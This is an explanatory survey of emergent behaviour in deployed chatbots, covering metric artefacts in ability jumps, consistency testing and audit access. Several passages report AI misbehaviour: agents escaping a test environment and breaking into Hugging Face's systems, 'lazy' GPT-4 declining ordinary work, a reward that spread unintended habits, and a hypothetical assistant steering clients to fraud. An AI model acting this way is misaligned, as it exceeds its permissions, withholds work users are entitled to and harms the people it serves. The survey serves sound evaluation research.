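# Detecting and measuring emergent behaviour in deployed language models: consistency, preference and memory-like responses

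## What does it mean to call a deployed chatbot's behaviour emergent?

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, using a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. The model's developer, the organisation that trains it, decides much of how it will behave, but chatbots also show habits that nobody planned. Researchers and users often call these habits "emergent", a word with several meanings that don't fit together well. A deployed model is a trained model in use by real people, together with the instructions, tools and memory features around it. Researchers who study emergent behaviour in deployed models try to find such habits, measure how often they occur, and work out whether they come from the model or from something else in the product.

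The behaviours reported in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, vary widely. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Two years earlier, users complained that the chatbot was lazy. Semafor reported that when Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked GPT-4 for a list of upcoming calendar dates, it suggested he try a different tool, and when he asked for roughly 50 lines of code, it gave him a few examples. In September 2024, a Reddit user posted a conversation that ChatGPT appeared to have started by itself with the question "How was your first week at high school?", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT 'Coming Alive' Fears* (2024).

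### How a chatbot produces an answer

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In post-training, the developer turns this general predictor into an assistant, partly by training it to imitate examples of good answers and partly by using rewards. With rewards, the model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the weights are adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

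A scoring system can favour things its designers did not intend, which is how OpenAI's models came to mention goblins. The company had built a reward to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers where the Nerdy setting was off.

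Conversations do not change a deployed model's weights, which normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. The same question can still get different answers because software draws each token at random using probabilities the network computes, so a single strange answer may be due to chance. Before converting the network's raw scores to probabilities, the software divides them by a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the choice on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a network with fixed weights is deterministic in theory, and that the variation comes from sampling settings such as temperature and from tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

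A model produces each response using only its weights and its context, which is all the text it receives for that response. Besides the user's latest message, the context usually includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator (the organisation that runs the product). The user may never see these instructions. The software may also add documents or notes from elsewhere.

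Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless software stores it. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for the interface programmers use to reach its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the calling program sends the full conversation history every time. When a chatbot picks up a remark from ten minutes earlier, the remark is in the transcript it has just received. The caller can also write the earlier "assistant" messages, in which case the model continues from words it never produced. Anthropic is testing an exception in which its servers, rather than the model, store the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

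This explains the high-school question, at least in outline. OpenAI told the press that a message had failed to send properly and appeared blank. It said ChatGPT then "either gave a generic response or drew on ChatGPT's memory", as quoted by Tech.co. Memory is a product feature that stores details about a user for later chats.

Software can also take memory away. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat at every turn, which "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints of that period to three product changes, including this one. The changes did not affect programmers who used the API directly.

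### Three meanings of "emergent"

In much of the research literature, "emergent" describes only an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. The usual definition, from Wei and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), is that small models lack the ability, large ones have it, and extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition is a stock example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), cite an accuracy of 1% for a model with six billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way they score the answers.

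Other researchers call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues list such claims about numerical understanding, analogy and legal reasoning. This definition doesn't depend on the model's size or require the behaviour to be useful, so the goblins seem to qualify. But they qualify only if intention is what counts, because OpenAI's training did reward creature metaphors, although OpenAI did not know it. If "emergent" meant "absent from the training signal", the goblins would not qualify, and neither would most habits that somebody eventually traces to a cause. For deployed models, it is better to define emergent behaviour by the developer's intention, as behaviour that nobody deliberately trained or specified.

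Behaviour may also be called emergent simply because it surprises people after release. By May 2026 hundreds of Reddit users had complained that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep, in one case at 8:30 in the morning. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee called this a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. Outside experts suggested that the model was repeating phrases from its training text, responding to a hidden system prompt, or producing wrap-up phrases such as "good night" because its context was nearly full. These guesses place the cause in different parts of the system.

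A behaviour can be emergent in one of these senses and not in another. Three-digit addition appeared abruptly, but researchers found it on a standard test, not through public complaints. The goblins were unplanned and surprised OpenAI, yet its account does not link them to model size. Claude Code's forgetfulness also surprised people, but it was not a trait of the model.

The lazy answers are harder to classify. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI responded to the complaints by saying that it had not updated GPT-4 Turbo since 11 November 2023 and that "model behavior can be unpredictable". If the model had not been updated, any change after that date came from something around it or from users sharing their experiences. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an update the following February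 after which ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", but this does not reveal the cause. Surprise is a weak basis for classifying a case like this because it depends on what the developer expected and how hard it had looked, and it fades once somebody investigates.

### The stricter demand from complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think most of this usage misses the point. For them, a system shows emergence when it reorganises in a way that permits a new, smaller description, which predicts the system's behaviour without the details of its parts. The change need not be abrupt or surprising. In their main example, a physicist could track the position and momentum of every molecule in a fluid, but a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure are enough to predict its flow.

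Applied to a language model, the demand is that good performance go together with simplified internal representations that actually produce it. Krakauer and colleagues give five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- a new internal organisation appears as the system grows;
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition;
- the model exploits compressed representations of its data;
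- it discovers new basic units for encoding regularities;
- what it learned on one task works on others.

Training makes a claim of emergence harder to support. No one designed or selected the atoms in quartz to produce a voltage under pressure, but training has adjusted every component of a language model to fit human text. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a behaviour emergent if training has in effect programmed it, and they argue that settling the question requires examining the model's internals as well as its outward behaviour. They discuss OthelloGPT, a network that was trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and turned out to contain a representation of the board. They hesitate to call even this emergent, because another study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves was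 weak.

More recently, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provided better evidence of this type. It examined attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier tokens bear on the next one. Patching a small set of these heads, which means intervening on their activity from outside, can bring out an ability before it arises naturally in training. The heads are the kind of compact internal cause that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, although the finding concerns abilities and not stylistic habits.

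Havlík defends a looser usage. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, and an ability such as recognising a cat is spread across the weights rather than held in any one neuron or layer. Havlík therefore calls the ability an emergent property of the whole. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, also makes novelty the defining feature, meaning a property that the parts lack, and adds that no one has established that unpredictability is either necessary or sufficient for emergence. Nearly everything a network does would pass this test, including correct spelling, so the test cannot help distinguish one report from another. The stricter test has the opposite problem. Even OpenAI's account of the goblins, which is unusually detailed about rewards and data, identifies no internal variable that predicts when a goblin will appear, and neither do users' reports of laziness or bedtime advice.

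### Three patterns and what would count against them

Most of the practical work therefore stays with behaviour and leaves open what happens inside the model, including whether it has experiences.

Consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers across repeated runs, rewordings and settings. The answers need not match word for word, since random sampling changes the wording. A claim of consistency fails if the pattern vanishes in a fresh conversation, when the question is rephrased or when the system prompt is removed. The goblin pattern passed a similar check. OpenAI tracked creature words during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The prompt raised the rate, but it could not have been the whole cause.

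A preference is a stable tendency to choose one option over another, and the term does not imply feeling. A model's stated preferences are what it writes that it would choose, and its revealed preferences are what it chooses when it must then carry out the choice. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 expressed a preference for more creative and narrative tasks than an earlier model did. It also notes that Mythos 5 repeatedly produced text urging Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value. If a model's choice changes when the options swap positions, or differs from the choice it said it would make, that is evidence against a preference.

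By this standard, the lazy answers do not yet show a preference for avoiding work. Wensing gave GPT-4 one task at a time, so it had no alternative to choose. A short reply to a request for 50 lines of code could equally reflect an instruction to be brief. If a model could do both a long task and a short one, and kept choosing the short one when the prompt was reworded, that would be evidence of a preference.

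A memory-like response is output that appears to use information from an earlier interaction, whatever the cause. To tell whether such a response could be a guess, we can check whether a stranger would get the same output. For example, a question about the first week of high school would suit many teenagers in mid-September, and if a brand-new account received it after a blank message, a good guess would be enough to explain it. Guessing is a less likely explanation for specific details. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had addressed people by names they had never given it. ChatGPT is unlikely to have guessed these names, but they may have reached the context another way, such as through account details. If a name is found in the context, its use is no longer evidence that the model itself retained it.

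### Who can see what

Which of these checks a person can carry out depends on access.

| | Outputs | Logs and full context | Weights | Training data and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own conversations | Only the visible part | No, unless published | No, unless published |
| Outside researcher | Whatever they can generate or collect | Rarely | Only if published or by agreement | Rarely |
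| Operator using another firm's model | All of its own product's | Yes, for its own product | No, unless published | No, unless published |
| Developer | All of its own products' | Yes, for its own products | Yes | Yes |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose assistant, which runs on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs, prompts and stored documents, and can replay the parts it controls, but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether tampered training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who has only the outputs must infer the cause by probing, and reaches a much less certain conclusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position "grey-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses that term for a partial view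 of the model's own workings, such as its sampling probabilities, and classes access to logs and training data as "outside-the-box", so a claim of grey-box access can mean two different things.

Developers decide what access outsiders get, and mostly let them only send inputs and read outputs. More access alone would not be enough, because researchers also need data and computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports, for example, that after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices.

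Developers do not see all of a model's behaviour either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and external researchers often observe behaviour that may never come up in controlled tests. User complaints about an overfamiliar tone, for example, prompted OpenAI's first check on its models' verbal tics. But only OpenAI could find, from its own traffic, that the Nerdy personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Users with the setting on would have honestly described the same model very differently from users with it off.

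For a memory-like response, the decisive evidence is the full context the model received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun class this context among the shortest-lived evidence in an investigation, because systems rarely keep it. If nobody logged it, even the developer may not be able to tell where a name or a remark about high school came from.

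## Are sudden jumps in ability real or produced by the metric?

A new version of a language model may do something the old version seemed unable to do at all. Training may have produced something new inside the network, or the model may have been improving steadily while the scoring method didn't register the improvement until late. Researchers have debated these two explanations since 2022, mostly by comparing models of different sizes, so "emergent" in this debate means appearing suddenly as models are scaled up.

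### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected test results from several families of models, each containing models of roughly the same design but different sizes. They plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. On eight tasks, scores stayed near the level of random guessing until computation reached some threshold, then rose well above that level.

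On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Word in Context, a test of word meaning, shows why sudden jumps in ability worried people who wanted to forecast what models would do. The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general type, which beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

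Wei and colleagues thought that a model's abilities depend on more than its size. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both more than twice its size, scored near chance. Better training data may have been the reason.

The sudden jumps in test scores were puzzling because the model's average loss falls smoothly as training computation grows, over more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss, which training minimises, measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

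### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, following (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting a single token right, p, is e^(−loss), which rises gradually towards 1 as N grows. If an answer has L tokens and the grader accepts it only when every token matches, the chance of a correct answer is about p^L.

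The exponent does all the damage. For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | about 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | about 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | about 82% |

A model that goes from 0.95 to 0.99 gains four percentage points in per-token accuracy and 46 in exact match. Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would think that the weakest model could not do the task and that the strongest had learned it. The middle column shows a steady fall in mistakes, using a measure close to token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one.

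The formula wrongly treats errors on different tokens as independent. In a sum, for example, a wrong carry also spoils the next digit. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the assumption is false, but they use the formula because its curves look very much like the published ones.

Small tests make the illusion stronger. A test of 100 questions cannot produce a score between zero and 1%, so a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70, and an expected exact-match score of about 0.08%, would almost always get zero. Gaps between model sizes also contribute. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Any improvement spread over the wide gap between the last two would look like one step.

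"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the metric produces the jumps, using four models of different sizes and two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased, but when the same answers were scored by token edit distance, performance improved steadily. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on accuracy.

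Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that exact matching might hide gradual improvement, and on six tasks they had found the loss improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold. The model gets the mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability, so raising that probability from 10% to 30% doesn't improve the score if a wrong option is at 31%.

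Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 test tasks. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for over 92% of the jumps in a list Wei had marked by hand. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in small networks that reconstruct images. The networks' error fell smoothly, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the skill all at once.

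"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" provides strong evidence about the particular jumps it re-scored. It says explicitly that it does not show language models cannot have emergent abilities, and it was written without access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the model families in the original claims. The jumps can still matter to users. A computer command with one wrong token may not run, so going from 1% to 82% of commands correct makes the model much more useful to someone who needs them. But a jump like this does not show that anything sudden happened inside the model.

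### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which even a continuous metric shows no improvement at first, which suggests that the choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden jump. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to three trillion tokens, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, then plotted scores on 12 datasets against loss instead of model size.

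Models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

For the two exam sets, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve slightly before the threshold, but this is weak evidence of the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues predicted. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75 (0.75² for the right option plus three times 0.25² for the wrong ones), and one that guesses confidently does worse. Before the threshold,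 the models had got no better than 0.75, so they may have been learning to spread probability across the options and not learning any answers. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence of a growing ability unless researchers compare it with guessing. The same caution applies to the LaMDA re-scoring, but not to the arithmetic results, which did not use the Brier score.

A threshold in loss also explains why thresholds in size kept changing. With a fixed amount of training text, a model must reach a certain size to get its loss below 2.2, but a smaller model can do so with more or better text. Du and colleagues point to LLaMA-13B, which outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens.

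The evidence better supports a late start than a sudden jump, because scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. That threshold applies only to this setup, since loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. The four datasets also cover only two kinds of test, each in two languages.

A flat stretch in average performance may also hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Wu and Lo, who divided MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first got worse and then improved, while performance on easy ones improved, got worse, and improved again. When easy questions are improving and hard ones are getting worse, the average can stay nearly flat, and it rises sharply once both are improving. Using the two trends, Wu and Lo forecast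 when the jump would come more accurately than the usual method of fitting a single S-shaped curve. If they are right, some of the flat stretch before the jump in MMLU results comes from averaging across difficulty levels, rather than from the choice of metric or the sudden appearance of a new ability.

Even where a better metric removes the sharpness, it may not make the result predictable. Wei and colleagues had claimed that the jumps were both sharp and unpredictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question tracked training computation. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.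 When they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options, that share dropped to about 40%. It was almost the same with the Brier score and lower still with accuracy.

The cause is the probability that the model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 will get the question right if the other 0.6 is divided equally among three wrong options, but wrong if one of them gets all of it. To forecast the score, one must also forecast how the probability of each wrong option will change, and those changes do not cancel out when averaged over many questions. All three people who wrote the *Mirage* paper also co-wrote this one, so by their own account, the "smooth, continuous, predictable changes" that *Mirage* described in 2023 need some qualification.

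### Abrupt changes within one training run

Comparisons between models of different sizes always leave gaps. Following a single model through training leaves fewer, because researchers can save copies as often as they like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research into how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Much of its case rests on evidence from following models through training.

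Their clearest example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the additional text improves the model's predictions. This measure is continuous, yet it changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. During the same period the models formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. For example, after "A B C A B", an induction head raises the probability of C.

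Olsson and colleagues also changed the network's design so that these heads could form more easily. Single-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. Since changing the mechanism changed when the jump happened, it is hard to dismiss the jump as a product of the scoring.

Overall loss can stay smooth while a model learns particular skills suddenly. One explanation is that the model learns many small skills abruptly but at different times, depending on how often the training text requires them, so their sum looks like steady progress. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti et al., 2025) looked for such skills by splitting the changes in loss on individual examples into components, each following one direction in which training moves the weights, and grouping examples whose components changed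 in similar ways. Some groups corresponded to a recognisable bit of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and improved suddenly at an identifiable point in training.

But the ordinary loss for these groups stayed smooth. The breakthrough appeared in a component of the loss, and sometimes a contrasting group of examples got worse on that component as the first group improved. A user of the model would have noticed nothing sudden. Abrupt learning can therefore occur while a metric stays smooth, but this is weak evidence about the jumps in test scores that started the argument.

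Conversely, gradual changes inside a model can produce a sudden jump in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually and their combined effect was a sharp change in performance. In another well-studied case, a small network first memorises the answers to arithmetic problems and only much later, quite suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Measurements of its internals show that the general method had been forming all along, while the network's output still relied mostly on memorised answers. Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

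### Is it only better use of the prompt?

Lu and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* As Krakauer and colleagues summarise it, larger models are predictably better at using the examples in a prompt. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, also makes them better at doing what a prompt asks. On this view, a model that suddenly passes a test of legal reasoning, for example, may have become good enough at using the prompt to apply abilities it already had, without gaining a separate ability to reason about law.

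The first eight jumps that Wei and colleagues plotted all came from prompts that contained worked examples, so a model that could not learn from examples was likely to fail whatever else it knew. They also cite evidence that instruction tuning hurt models with eight billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got a similar benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, which suggests that the training method mattered as much as the size.

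However, the argument leaves a good deal unexplained. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, all four datasets with a threshold used prompts with worked examples, but so did four of the eight on which scores rose smoothly, so better use of examples cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Instruction tuning cannot explain it either, because the models had none. The argument also doesn't explain why in-context learning can itself appear abruptly during training, as it does when induction heads form. Still, if the argument is correct, 50 newly passed tests may reflect a single improvement.

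Havlík argues that disputes over metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning all miss what emergence is. Even if that is true, a developer still has to find out what changed between the old and new versions of a product.

### Checking an apparent new ability

A release usually gives the developer two versions to compare, and they may differ in size, training data and post-training at once. With only two data points, the developer can tell whether there was a change and what kind, but not whether it was sudden.

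The easiest check is for the developer to rescore the saved outputs of both versions with partial credit, using edit distance for strings, marks for intermediate steps in mathematics, or the probability of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. If the old version already got 95% of tokens right, the new version is making fewer mistakes with an ability the old one already had. Any continuous score needs a guessing baseline beside it, as the Brier score of 0.75 illustrates. The exact-match score is still worth reporting because it is closer to what users experience.

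A test may also be too small to distinguish an ability that is absent from one that is rare. If the old version got none of 200 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still runs up to about 1.5%. That range includes the one-in-90 success rate of the model in the first row of the table above, which gets 80% of its tokens correct. Differences between versions need intervals too. If the old version gets 30 of 100 questions right and the new one 40, the gain is ten percentage points, give or take 13, treating the two samples as independent. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the margin falls to about four points. When both versions answer the same questions, the developer can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions on which they disagree.

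Developers also run many tests, and some will show a gain by luck. If nothing had changed between two versions, 200 tests at the usual 5% level would still produce about ten "significant" differences, half of them apparent gains. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this affected the original claims. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million. These figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough for a few curves to look dramatic by chance. Developers can guard against this by treating the first result as a lead and testing it again on fresh questions.

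A single prompt can favour one version for reasons largely unrelated to ability, such as answer format, so evaluators should test both versions with several wordings, with and without worked examples. On Word in Context, GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development questions, slightly above chance, when the prompt contained several examples instead of one, but the improvement did not hold up on the separate test set. Evaluators should therefore choose prompts using one set of questions and report scores on another.

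None of this protects against contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. A memorised answer raises both the exact-match score and the continuous score under many prompts. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspected contamination in one of their five model families because its results were slightly out of line with the rest. Developers can search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders usually can't. Anyone can write new questions or change the numbers in old ones. If the new version's advantage disappears on these, that version was probably trained on the original questions.

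The last check is to test the old version as thoroughly as the new one. Developers tend to spend weeks finding out what a new model can do, then compare it with a score the old model got from a standard prompt. A fair comparison gives both models worked examples and room to reason step by step. The developer can also fine-tune the old version by training it briefly on examples of the task. Barez and colleagues report work by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning lowered the threshold at which abilities appeared, so that weaker models showed them. Snell and colleagues measured how far this threshold moved with more fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

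If the old version succeeds with only a better prompt, its users already had access to the ability, and the new release just made it easier to reach. Any safety assessment that rated the old version incapable of the task was wrong, and needs to be redone if that version is still in use.

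## When is a model's behaviour consistent enough to count as its own?

A chatbot may seem cautious, agreeable or fond of a certain phrase only because of how somebody prompted it. If the trait belongs to the model, it should still appear when incidental details of the prompt change.

Researchers use "consistency" to mean four different things. The first is whether a model gives the same answer when the same prompt is run again. The second is whether its answer stays the same when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. The third is whether it behaves the same way at the start of a conversation and 40 messages later, or in a tax program and a companionship app. The fourth is whether its description of itself matches the choices it makes when a task calls for them. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

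### Why the same question gets different answers

Most variation between runs comes from random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, because the software then always takes the most probable token. The same prompt still often produces different text, even when people run a model on their own machines.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, starts its explanation with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

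A language model's answer to the same prompt can vary with how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers up, which can slightly change the results. The effect is usually tiny, but where two tokens are almost tied it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then be different. Many programmers blamed the variation on the chip's parallel processors, which finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the ordinary running of a language model, where an identical set of requests gives an identical result.

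A different answer at temperature zero may mean only that the server was busier. A hundred identical answers at temperature zero provide little more evidence than one, and they don't show how often users will see that answer at the product's normal temperature.

### Ten phrasings of one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot approves of white lies. She writes ten phrasings of a yes/no question, runs each one 50 times in fresh conversations, and gets "yes" in 300 of the 500 answers. Two different models could produce that 60%. One answers "yes" about 60% of the time to every phrasing. The other answers "yes" to six of the phrasings on all 50 runs and "no" to the other four on all 50.

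The variance between phrasings tells them apart. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of all the answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. That total splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between phrasings + average variance within a phrasing

If p_j is the "yes" rate for phrasing j and p is the overall rate, the variance between phrasings is the average of (p_j − p)², and the variance within phrasings is the average of p_j(1 − p_j).

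| "Yes" rates of the ten phrasings | Between phrasings | Within phrasings | Share between |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Five at 80%, five at 40% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Six at 100%, four at 0% | 0.24 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is a simple version of the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which measures how alike the members of a group are. Real data would not give exactly zero in the top row, because with 50 runs per phrasing, chance alone moves each rate by about seven percentage points (the square root of 0.24/50). The ten rates would therefore typically run from about 50% to 70%, and only a wider spread suggests that wording matters.

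The model in the top row has a weak general tendency. Two runs of the same prompt will contradict each other 48% of the time, but an eleventh phrasing would very probably also get "yes" about 60% of the time. For the model in the bottom row, the 60% figure depends on which phrasings the researcher chose. If she had written nine phrasings that get "yes" and one that gets "no", she would have reported 90%.

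If all 500 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about four points either way. For the bottom-row model it is about 30 points, because its answers amount to only ten independent observations, one per phrasing. Running each phrasing 5,000 times would not shrink that margin. Yet this model would get a perfect score on any test that only repeats prompts, while the model with the general tendency would do badly.

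Before calling the bottom-row model incoherent, the researcher should reread the four phrasings that got "no". They may ask whether white lies are wrong, while the other six ask whether they are acceptable. In that case the model's answers are consistent, and the fault is in the list of phrasings. Or those four may put "no" before "yes", and the model may be picking whichever comes first, which would also be a stable habit but one unrelated to lying.

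### Right once or right every time

Consistency is easier to score when questions have correct answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout. Each model answered every prompt six times.

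The usual score, pass@1, is the share of runs that are correct, or c/n for c correct answers in n runs. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues use pass^k, the probability that k runs picked from the n are all correct:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that gets a prompt right on five of six runs has a pass@1 of 83% but a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family gives the probability that all 16 runs, four for each prompt, are correct.

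The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 runs had to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Small differences between models on a single try became larger when all 16 runs counted. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

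Requiring 16 successes in a row would lower almost any score. If a model had a 97% chance of success on every run and its errors occurred at random, it would pass only about 61% of families. The top models passed far more than that, so their errors must cluster. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from prompts that it got right only sometimes.

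The errors cluster on particular prompts more than on particular skills. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) within families was only 0.09 to 0.20. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts produced only 11 failed runs in total. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the mugs in one picture therefore learns something about that picture but little about how the chatbot counts in general.

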